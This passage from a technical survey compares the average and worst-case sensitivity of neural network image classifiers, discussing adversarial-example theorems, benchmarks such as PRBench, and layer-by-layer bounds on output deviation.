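A weight of 20,000 would look suspicious in a trained network, but a deep network can produce a slope that large from small weights. For example, fifteen layers that each double their input together multiply it by 32,768.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, built such spikes in ReLU networks with bounded weights and any number of inputs d, and used them to show how many samples an algorithm needs to reconstruct an unknown network from its outputs. If we divide the input space into more small cubes than there are samples, at least one cube contains no sample. A network with a spike inside that cube outputs 0 at every sample, as does a network that is 0 everywhere, so no algorithm can distinguish the two using these samples. The same argument applies to finding the maximum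 sensitivity just by running the network.

The number of cubes of a given size grows exponentially with the input dimension d. For networks with 15 inputs, 7 layers of up to 45 neurons and weights between −2 and 2, an algorithm would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe to guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input. Berner and colleagues contrast this with the mean squared error, for which the required number of samples grows only polynomially with d. Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones does not remove the exponential growth.

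This is a worst-case result, meaning that each algorithm fails on at least one network in the class. It is still unknown whether typical networks are as difficult. Berner and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in ordinary training. When they trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable, its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19.

The argument also assumes that the algorithm sees only inputs and outputs. Anyone who can read the weights of the three-neuron network can find the spike immediately, because the biases give its position. This is why methods that prove upper bounds work from the weights.

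### Small errors that add up

A network's maximum deviation can be far above its average even if its function has no spike. One example is a single linear output with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image. All the weights are 0.01, and each input may be off by at most 0.1. The deviation is largest when every error is 0.1 and has the same sign, which gives 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. If the errors are independent and uniform, the root mean square deviation is 0.01 × √784 × 0.1/√3, or about 0.016. The maximum is 48 times as large.

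Random disturbances almost never come near that maximum. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its mean. If the terms lie in intervals of widths c₁, …, cₙ, the probability that the sum exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²))

Here each term is 0.01 times an error and lies in an interval of width 0.002. Half the maximum is t = 0.392, so the exponent is −98. The probability of reaching half the maximum, with either sign, is at most 2e⁻⁹⁸, which is below 10⁻⁴². If a trillion random disturbances were tested, the probability that any of them would reach half the maximum is below 10⁻³⁰.

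However, a disturbance as ordinary as a faint haze that brightens every pixel by 0.1 produces the maximum. The calculation above makes this seem impossible because it treats the pixel errors as independent, but a change in lighting affects all pixels together. If the same random error, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, is added to every pixel, the root mean square deviation rises to 0.45, and half of all disturbances reach at least half the maximum. The maximum is 0.784 in both cases, but the average depends on how the errors are related, which the designer may not know.

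For a linear output, the average does limit the maximum. The maximum is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the n weights, and the root mean square is proportional to their Euclidean norm. The sum is at most √n times the norm, so for independent uniform errors, whose standard deviation is δ/√3, the maximum is at most √(3n) times the root mean square. In this example, √(3n) is 48.5, and the maximum equals the bound because all the weights are equal. The bound does not hold for the spike because the spike is not linear.

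### Adding a Lipschitz constant

Real networks are not linear, so a bound needs a weaker assumption about how quickly the output can change. Let D(Δx) be the size of the output deviation, and suppose it has Lipschitz constant L in the infinity norm. Let m be its mean under uniform disturbances of size at most δ in d dimensions, and let M be its maximum. The Lipschitz constant alone limits M to Lδ. The question is whether knowing m can tighten this bound.

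Suppose D reaches M at some disturbance Δ*. Moving a distance r away from Δ* lowers D by at most Lr, so D is still at least M/2 at every allowed disturbance within r = M/(2L) of Δ*.

The next step is to find what share of the allowed disturbances lie that close. Each coordinate of the disturbance has an interval of length 2δ. In the worst case Δ* sits in a corner, and only a stretch of length r on one side of it is available in each coordinate. The share is therefore at least (r/2δ)ᵈ, which equals (M/4Lδ)ᵈ. Since D is at least M/2 there and never negative elsewhere,

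m ≥ (M/2) × (M/4Lδ)ᵈ

and rearranging gives

M^(d+1) ≤ 2m(4Lδ)ᵈ

This works well in one dimension. For the spike, L is 20,000 and δ is 0.5, so the Lipschitz constant alone gives an upper bound of 10,000. Also using the mean of 0.00005 gives M² ≤ 4, so the maximum M is at most 2. Its true value is 1.

In higher dimensions the bound soon becomes useless. It is smaller than Lδ only if

m < Lδ / (2 · 4ᵈ)

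The formula improves on the bound Lδ only if the mean is below about one two-millionth of Lδ with 10 inputs, or below 10⁻⁴⁷² times Lδ with 784 inputs. For the linear output with equal weights, L is 7.84 and Lδ is 0.784, which is the exact maximum. The mean deviation is about 0.013, and the formula gives a bound of 3.1, about four times Lδ.

A cleverer derivation could not remove the exponential dependence on d. Consider a network that outputs L times its smallest input when all its inputs are positive, and 0 otherwise. ReLU neurons can compute this, because the smaller of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). Around the nominal input 0, the maximum deviation is Lδ, which the network reaches when every error equals δ. All d errors are positive with probability 1/2ᵈ, and the smallest of them then averages δ/(d + 1), so the mean deviation is

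Lδ / ((d + 1) · 2ᵈ)

For 784 inputs, that is about 10⁻²³⁹ times the maximum. Finding L for a deep network is hard, but even an engineer who knew both L and m exactly could not rule out a deviation of Lδ.

### Noise and the distance to a decision boundary

For classifiers, researchers have mostly compared the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the label with the amount of random noise the classifier tolerates. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that for linear classifiers the tolerated noise is larger by a factor proportional to √d.

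Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary brings the input closer to it. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a squared component of 1/d, on average, along any given line. Random noise of Euclidean size η therefore typically moves the input only about η/√d toward or away from the boundary. To reach a boundary at distance r, the noise typically needs a size of about √d × r.

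The exact factor depends on how often the noise may change the label. If at most 1% of random directions may change it and d is 784, Fawzi and colleagues' bounds put the factor between 8.6 and 19. Approximating the component by a normal distribution gives √784/2.33, or about 12. For 3,072 inputs, the same approximation gives about 24.

They also measured the factor for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose boundary is placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The two tasks were telling 4s from 5s in MNIST, which has 784 inputs, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. They scaled every image to Euclidean norm 1 and tried 500 random directions per image.

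| Task | Boundary | Smallest disturbance | Tolerated noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| MNIST | quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| MNIST | cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The ratios for the linear classifiers match the approximation, and those for the curved boundaries are close to it, although the theorem does not cover curved boundaries. Both linear classifiers tolerated noise almost as large as the image, but a chosen disturbance of 4% to 8% of that size changed the label.

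### The curvature condition

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers. They also considered disturbances that are partly random and partly chosen. Draw a random subspace of dimension m, then search inside it for the smallest disturbance that changes the label. With m = 1 the search runs along a single random line, and with m = d it covers every disturbance. Let r be the size of the smallest disturbance overall and r_S the size of the smallest one in the subspace. With high probability,

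0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) · r ≤ r_S ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) · r

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the accepted probability of failure. They are close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred. For a single random line they are much further apart, because the line may be almost parallel to the boundary.

The theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat. To measure flatness, Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary from both sides. At each point they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and R is the radius of the smallest of these balls. The curvature κ is 1/R, and for every class whose boundary is close to the input the theorem assumes

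κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where r is now the distance to that class's boundary. When ζ₂ is close to 1, R must be at least 5d/m times that distance. For a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, that means 500 times. For a single random line and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, R must be more than 750,000 times the distance, and the large ζ₂ at m = 1 makes the requirement stricter still.

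To test the prediction, Fawzi and colleagues measured r_S and r on 1,000 images for each of four trained networks: LeNet on MNIST, LeNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They divided the average ratio of r_S to r by √(d/m), so a result of 1 would match the prediction exactly. For subspaces with 1% to 25% of the full dimension, the results ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest disturbance was therefore only 10 or 11 times as large as the smallest overall. A disturbance of that size could still be too small to see on ImageNet images.

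These tests support the formula for moderately large m. They do not include m = 1, the case of purely random noise, where the curvature condition is strictest. Fawzi and colleagues also did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They instead plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost flat except where the boundaries of several classes meet, but a boundary that looks flat in a few slices can bend sharply in other directions.

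If the condition were known to hold, the average would have a limited use: a designer could estimate the distance to the boundary by measuring the tolerated noise and dividing it by √d. Dividing by √d is not justified without the condition.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how rarely noise crosses a perfectly flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance r away and the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius δ, with δ at least r, the probability of crossing is at most

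½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2)

With 3,072 inputs and noise up to ten times the distance, this is about 10⁻⁷. The chance that any of 2,000 such disturbances to an image changes its label is below 0.02%.

Sutton and colleagues found a real gap between chosen and random disturbances in trained networks, but a smaller one than the flat-boundary formula predicts. In two-class problems from CIFAR-10, they used a gradient-based search to find a small label-changing disturbance for about 90% of the test images. They then gave each of those images 2,000 random disturbances of up to ten times that size. At least one changed the label for 41% of the images (the median over pairs of classes), compared with 0.17% when the random disturbances were at most twice the size. Either the boundaries bend toward the images, or the search overestimated the distances from the images to the boundaries.

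Sutton and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images during training, which penalises average sensitivity. Even large noise did not make the networks much less susceptible to deliberately chosen disturbances, and it greatly reduced their accuracy. Averaging a network's output over random noise gives a modified network that can be certified, but the guarantee does not apply to the original network.

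### How near the boundary is in random networks

The √d results compare noise with the smallest label-changing disturbance, but don't determine how small that disturbance is. Fawzi and colleagues had already bounded its average size for linear classifiers in 2015. When the two classes are equally common and the classifier has no bias term, the average distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term that grows with the error rate. If the average image of a 4 looks much like the average image of a 5, every linear classifier that separates them accurately must have a boundary close to the images.

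For a linear classifier with random weights w, the score w·x typically has magnitude about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, about ‖x‖/√d. With d = 150,528 input dimensions, that is 0.26% of the length of x.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with suggesting that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear over large regions. A series of theorems confirms a version of this for networks with random weights, as they have before training.

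Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that, for any fixed input x, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, moving the input along the gradient of the output flips the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one straight step along the gradient is enough in two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered deeper networks without requiring the layers to shrink, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit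 on width by proving that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, which is easier than proving it in every direction.

Convolutional networks were harder because their neurons share weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a geometric argument that does not involve the gradient. The argument is simplest for activation functions such as tanh, for which negating the input negates the output. Among all the inputs that can be made by rotating x, the network's output is positive for about half and negative for the rest. In high dimensions, almost every point of such a set lies close to any given half of it, so x almost certainly has a near neighbour whose output has the opposite sign. A longer version of the argument covers ReLU networks of constant depth. The proof does not show how to find the neighbour.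 The distance it guarantees depends mainly on the number of channels (values per pixel), so the guarantee is of no use for a colour photograph, which has only three.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) gave a method for finding such a disturbance and shortened the distance required. They proved that in a random convolutional network, one gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. The step's length does not grow with d, while the length of an input whose entries are mostly well away from zero is proportional to √d, so the step's relative size is about 1/√d. This is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a disturbance of that order.

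Their proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output is at most some constant a in absolute value. The gradient at the input has length at least C. Within a distance 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3. Suppose the output is positive, and move the input steadily against the gradient. The slope along the way is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. Over a distance of 2a/C the output falls by at least

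(2C/3) × (2a/C) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the output must pass zero. A little more work shows that one straight step is enough. Because the network is nearly linear over this distance, a random disturbance of the same length would change the output only about 1/√d as much.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU itself but includes smooth versions of it, and layers that do not widen too quickly. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must be at least some constant times the logarithm of the number of pixels. Daniely and Mehalel do not give that constant, so it isn't clear that their result covers ordinary colour images.

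### What changes with training and depth

These theorems hold the depth fixed while d grows, and their constants may depend on the depth in any way. If each layer loosened the bound by a factor of only 2, fifty layers would loosen it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, √d is only 388, so the guaranteed distance would be far longer than the input. The theorems therefore establish little about a particular network with dozens of layers.

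Training pushes the scores of training examples away from zero, which moves the boundary further from them, but it can also make the gradient steeper, which brings the boundary closer. The theorems for random weights do not determine which effect is larger. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, note more generally that a property of random networks may disappear in trained ones.

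One proof concerns training itself, for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. It assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and training inputs that all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Once training has separated the two classes, the network approaches a solution in which a single disturbance, added or subtracted depending on the class, flips the output for every training example. With N examples split fairly evenly between the classes, the disturbance's length is at most a constant times √(d/N), whatever the network's width. If the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, N can be proportional to d, and the disturbance is again about 1/√d of the input's length.

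Vardi and colleagues also construct a much more robust network for the same training data, in which each training example has its own neuron that stays off for all the others. If the cosine of the angle between any two examples is at most one half in absolute value, a disturbance must exceed an eighth of the input's length to change the label of any example. The small distance to the boundary therefore comes from the training method, since neither the data nor the architecture forces it.

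The proof requires that there be fewer training examples than input dimensions, or at least that only a few examples lie exactly at the margin. CIFAR-10 does not meet the first condition, because it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input dimensions each. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments on data sets with many more examples than input dimensions, and found that the same kind of disturbance still changed the labels of almost all the examples.

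## Experiments that measure both on the same networks

A small average sensitivity does not guarantee a small maximum, but the two might still occur together in the networks people train. To test this, researchers have trained networks in different ways and measured their responses to random disturbances and to disturbances chosen by search. In most of these experiments, training that lowers the maximum also lowers the average, but training that lowers the average often leaves the maximum almost unchanged.

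### Training on noise and training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the main way to lower maximum sensitivity during training. For each training image, the algorithm searches within the bound for a disturbance that maximizes the loss. It then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the disturbed images. Another method adds a random disturbance to each image, which takes less computation than searching for one.

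Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in PRBench, a benchmark of 229 trained networks that covers 13 training methods, 10 architectures and 7 image datasets. They estimated probabilistic robustness from 100 random disturbances per test image. For the worst case, they ran several searches, including AutoAttack, which combines different search methods. Their main example is ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The training disturbances were at most 8/255, or about 0.03, in the infinity norm. All figures below except the times are percentages:

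| Training method | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.0 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 0.0 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 48.99 | 25 |
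| MART | 82.26 | 99.56 | 93.93 | 46.94 | 22 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 99.27 | 93.24 | 48.41 | 36 |
| CLP | 81.47 | 99.53 | 94.54 | 49.05 | 36 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 44.77 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 44.01 | 160 |

CVaR trains on the worst of several random disturbances, and all the methods below it train on disturbances found by search. PGD is plain adversarial training. TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP add a penalty when the network's outputs for the original and disturbed images differ. KL-PGD searches like TRADES but trains like PGD. AT-PR searches for the harmful disturbance surrounded by the largest region of other harmful disturbances.

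Training on uniform noise raised probabilistic robustness at radius 0.12 from 47% to 70%, but AutoAttack still succeeded on every test image. PGD training raised probabilistic robustness to 95%, and AutoAttack failed on 46% of the images. However, PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 11 percentage points and took ten times as long.

Some of this asymmetry is logically necessary, because if no disturbance within the bound changes an image's class, random ones can't change it either. AutoAttack failed on 55% of the images that the PGD-trained network classified correctly, which by this reasoning guarantees a probabilistic robustness of only about 55%. The measured value was 99.6%, so random disturbances rarely changed the class even on images where AutoAttack succeeded.

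### Stability and accuracy under noise

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness without separate training for it. They measure probabilistic robustness only on the images that a network classifies correctly without a disturbance, whereas accuracy under attack is measured on all test images. A network that classifies fewer images correctly can therefore still score well on probabilistic robustness if it is stable on those images.

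Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93% for the network trained on uniform noise and 84% for the PGD-trained network. At radius 0.12, the shares are 66% and 80%, respectively. However, a network trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 93.32% and a probabilistic robustness of 85.32%. An engineer who expects only random noise and wants as many correct answers as possible may therefore do better with noise training.

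There are also exceptions on the benchmark's own measure. On MNIST, with noise of up to 0.45 per pixel, the CVaR-trained network had the highest probabilistic robustness, at 98.5%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained on Gaussian noise did slightly better under uniform noise than the networks trained with TRADES and MART, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero, compared with 29% and 30% for the other two.

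The gap is even larger for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to one another. At radius 0.12, after standard training, ViT-Large, a transformer with 307 million parameters, had a probabilistic robustness to random noise of 88%, compared with 47% for ResNet-18, but both had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. The transformers had been pre-trained and ResNet-18 had not, so size or architecture may not explain the improvement. Adversarial training with PGD raised ViT-Large's accuracy under AutoAttack to 43% and lowered its clean accuracy from 98% to 88%.

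### Whether the two measures rank networks alike

In the CIFAR-10 table, both measures separate the networks trained on searched disturbances from the others, but they rank the methods within that group differently. Of the group's seven methods, AT-PR has the highest probabilistic robustness but the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack.

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For the seven ResNet-18 networks, the rank correlation between probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03 and accuracy under AutoAttack is −0.88. It is 0.07 for WRN-28-10, a wider convolutional network, and −0.11 for VGG-19, an older design. The negative value for ResNet-18 may not be a general pattern, because there are only seven networks and their probabilistic robustness differs by less than half a percentage point. Still, testing these networks with random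 noise would have been a poor way to find the one most accurate under AutoAttack.

The measured worst-case accuracies may be too high, because a search can miss a harmful disturbance. The CVaR-trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 42% under a gradient search with 10 steps, 33% with 20 steps, and zero under AutoAttack. Under the first search alone, it would have looked almost as robust as the adversarially trained networks. The 46% for PGD training is likewise an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy. For the same reason, a search gives a lower bound on the maximum output deviation.

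### A scale from the mean to the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measured a whole family of quantities between the two extremes. Let ℓ be the loss on one image under a random disturbance. For an exponent q of at least 1, they calculate

‖ℓ‖_q = (E ℓ^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is the mean loss. Raising q gives more weight to large losses, and as q approaches infinity the result approaches the maximum loss, if the loss is continuous and the distribution covers all allowed disturbances. The exponent q is unrelated to the norm that limits the disturbance.

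The spike network with three ReLU neurons makes the scale concrete. Its output is zero except on one ten-thousandth of the allowed inputs, where it rises to 1. Putting its output deviation in place of ℓ gives (0.0001/(q + 1))^(1/q), which has these values:

| q | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.00005 | 0.0058 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

An exact calculation with a large q would therefore reveal the spike, but random sampling becomes less reliable as q grows. With q = 100, more than 99% of E ℓ^q comes from points where the output is above 0.95, and only one disturbance in 200,000 lands there. If none of the samples hits the spike, the estimate is zero for every q. More generally, an estimate from random samples cannot exceed the largest loss among those samples.

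Rice and colleagues therefore drew more of their samples from disturbances with high loss. Let z(t) = E ℓ^t. Its logarithm has the derivative

d/dt log z(t) = E(ℓ^t log ℓ) / E(ℓ^t)

The right-hand side is the average of log ℓ when the probability of drawing a disturbance is weighted by ℓ^t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q gives log z(q), and dividing by q gives the logarithm of ‖ℓ‖_q. They raised t in small steps from 0 to q, drew a disturbance at each step, and took the geometric mean of the losses. The draws start as ordinary random disturbances and concentrate where the loss is high as t increases. They drew the disturbances with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient to move through the allowed disturbances.

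They compared three CIFAR-10 networks with disturbances of up to 0.03 in the infinity norm. The last column comes from a gradient search with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random disturbances | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

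Ordinary sampling with 500 disturbances per image gave the same values as the weighted draws for q = 1. For the standard network at q = 1,000, it gave 1.216, about a quarter of the value from the weighted draws.

The network trained on random disturbances had the lowest mean loss, but the largest loss the search found for it was ten times that of the adversarially trained network. The ranking of the two networks switches somewhere between q = 10 and q = 100. On MNIST, the mean losses were much closer, at 0.032 for random training and 0.039 for adversarial training, while the largest losses found were 7.363 and 0.270, respectively.

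This seems to conflict with PRBench, where adversarial training usually improved behaviour under random noise, but the mean loss also includes the errors a network makes without any disturbance. For the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the value hardly changes between q = 1 and q = 100. If the loss varied much from one random disturbance to the next, a higher exponent would give a noticeably higher value. Random disturbances therefore have little effect on this network. It is less sensitive on average, and its high mean loss comes mainly from its lower accuracy on clean images.

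For the standard network, ‖ℓ‖_q is far below the maximum loss even at q = 1,000. If the loss equals M on a share p of the disturbances and is zero elsewhere, then ‖ℓ‖_q is M × p^(1/q). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a region half as wide as the full set in every coordinate fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of it, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. If the loss equals M only in that region, ‖ℓ‖_q at q = 1,000 is 12% of M.

The gap is much smaller when the disturbances have only a few dimensions. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops, each described by a few numbers. For a standard network, the value at q = 1,000 was 4.889 and the largest loss found was 5.625. Training on random transformations also lowered both measures here, the mean loss from 0.444 to 0.186 and the largest loss found from 5.625 to 2.021. Random training samples can cover a few dimensions fairly well, but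 not thousands.

Rice and colleagues also trained networks on the intermediate objectives. On MNIST, the largest loss found was 1.646 after training with weighted draws at q = 1,000, compared with 3.488 for ordinary random draws at the same exponent and 0.270 for adversarial training. Training on CIFAR-10 was difficult because it required many draws.

### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey and colleagues object that the exponent q has no clear practical meaning. They instead let the designer choose a share ρ of the disturbances to ignore. Their training objective replaces the maximum loss around each example with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the disturbances. With ρ = 0.01, that number is the 99th percentile of the loss.

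They argue that rare disturbances cause most of the drawbacks of adversarial training. They prove that, in certain high-dimensional problems, a classifier can be probabilistically robust without losing accuracy on clean inputs, but adversarial robustness reduces that accuracy. Probabilistic robustness also requires the same number of training examples as ordinary training, whereas adversarial robustness requires arbitrarily many in some problems.

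For the spike network, the 99th percentile of the deviation is zero because the spike covers only 0.01% of the disturbances. With ρ = 0.00005, the method can ignore only half the spike, and the value rises to 0.5. The method therefore cannot protect against a harmful region that covers a smaller fraction of the disturbances than ρ, however large the deviation inside it. This may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but not if someone is looking for that region.

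Percentiles are hard to optimise, so in practice the method minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the disturbances. It can be written as

CVaR = min over α of [α + E max(ℓ − α, 0)/ρ]

The best α is the percentile, and the second term adds the average excess above it. This form suits the gradient methods used to train networks. For the spike with ρ = 0.01, CVaR is 0.00005/0.01 = 0.005, so the spike raises CVaR slightly, though it doesn't affect the percentile.

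Robey and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, their CVaR training method beat all the alternatives they tried by six percentage points when an image had to withstand 99% of the disturbances. PRBench did not reproduce that advantage. Of the images the CVaR-trained network classified correctly, 92.6% met the 99% requirement, compared with 94.9% for the network trained with uniform noise and 98.0% for the one trained with PGD.

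Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation code also included images that the network misclassified without any disturbance, which they regard as an inconsistency. As a share of all test images, the figures are about 83% for CVaR, 89% for uniform noise and 82% for PGD. The comparison with adversarial training therefore depends on which images are included. Training with uniform noise does better than CVaR in either case and takes a twentieth of the training time.

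These percentages also depend on the sample size. PRBench counts an image as meeting the 99% requirement if at most one of 100 random disturbances changes its class. An image whose class changes under 2% of all possible disturbances would have about a 40% chance of passing this test.

### What errors under noise imply

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued for a closer link between the average and the worst case. If a network makes even a few errors under random noise in a high-dimensional space, most of the noisy images must be close to an image that the network misclassifies.

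The argument uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half. Then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within a Euclidean distance of

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

of a misclassified input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A flat boundary gives exactly this distance for the median copy, and any other shape brings the errors at least as close.

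With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, r is 0.23. For an image with 3,072 inputs, the noise has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is far closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases r to 0.48. A ten-thousandfold reduction in the error rate under noise may therefore little more than double the distance to the nearest error, which helps explain why noise training helped so little against AutoAttack.

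The theorem concerns the noisy copies, and the original image may be further from an error than they are. In an extreme case, all the errors could lie outside a sphere centred on the original image, with a radius of about 5.7 for a 1% error rate. The formula applies to the original image only if the boundary is roughly flat, which the √d results also require.

Errors under noise prove that harmful disturbances exist near typical noisy inputs, but a low error rate doesn't prove that they are far away, because r is only an upper limit on the distance. Seeing no errors in 100 random disturbances doesn't even rule out an error rate of 2%, since a network with that rate would still make no errors in 13% of such tests.

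### Average and largest gradients

Gradients offer another way to compare average and worst-case behaviour. At one image, the norm of the loss gradient multiplied by the size of the disturbance approximates the largest increase in loss that a small disturbance can cause. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) bounds the average case using the mean of this norm over the data, and the worst case using the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The average is over images, since the gradient norm already corresponds to the worst direction at each one.

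The paper proposes using the ratios of these two quantities between networks to predict their relative robustness. In one comparison, training with a gradient penalty increased the median distance to an adversarial example by a factor of 5, between the two predictions. The average gradient norm can therefore help predict robustness on a typical image, though the median distance gives little information about the most fragile one.

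*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2024) tracks the average Jacobian norm on data, the largest norm on the same data, and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant calculated from the weights. The gaps between these three values grow as networks become wider and as training continues. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the largest norm on the data and the upper bound, so a wider gap between those two leaves it more uncertain. The average norm cannot narrow this range because it never exceeds the largest norm on the data.

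### Targeted and shuffled disturbances

Most of these experiments measure losses or correct answers. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) measured the output deviation itself in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*. Their models predict how strongly small regions of the human brain respond to a picture. Each model has a pre-trained image network, whose weights stay fixed, and a linear layer fitted to brain scans of four people. They measured the maximum sensitivity of the predicted response.

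For each image, they searched for one disturbance that raised the prediction and another that lowered it, and kept the larger change. As a control, they shuffled the disturbance, which destroys its pattern but preserves its norm, making the comparison especially direct. The shuffled disturbances had little or no effect, while the targeted ones caused large changes at sizes that people could not see in a pilot test.

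The 14 standard networks predicted brain responses about equally well, but their sensitivities varied widely. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had similar prediction accuracy and much lower sensitivity, so adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on this task as it does in image classification. The searches took only a few gradient steps, for example five for a Euclidean bound of 5, so the true maximum sensitivities may be larger than those measured.

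## The layer-by-layer algorithm for maximum sensitivity

A search gives only a lower bound on the maximum sensitivity. In 2017, Xiang and colleagues, who rejected averages for safety verification, devised an algorithm that calculates an upper bound from the weights, one layer at a time. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018), the version published in an IEEE journal, uses the infinity norm for both inputs and outputs.

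### The calculation for one layer

Take a layer with nominal input x and disturbance bound δ. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each neuron, find the highest and lowest weighted sums that an allowed disturbance can produce.
2. Apply the activation function to both of these sums and to the nominal one.
3. Take the larger of the two deviations from the neuron's nominal output.
4. Take the largest deviation in the layer and use it as the disturbance bound for the next layer, whose nominal input is this layer's nominal output.

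The largest deviation in the last layer is the bound for the whole network.

Xiang and colleagues write the first step as two convex optimization problems per neuron and suggest standard solvers, but the solution is a simple formula. Each input error can be anywhere between −δ and δ, whatever the others are. The weighted sum is therefore highest when every error has size δ and the same sign as its weight, and lowest when all those signs are reversed:

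highest = w·x + b + δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

lowest = w·x + b − δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

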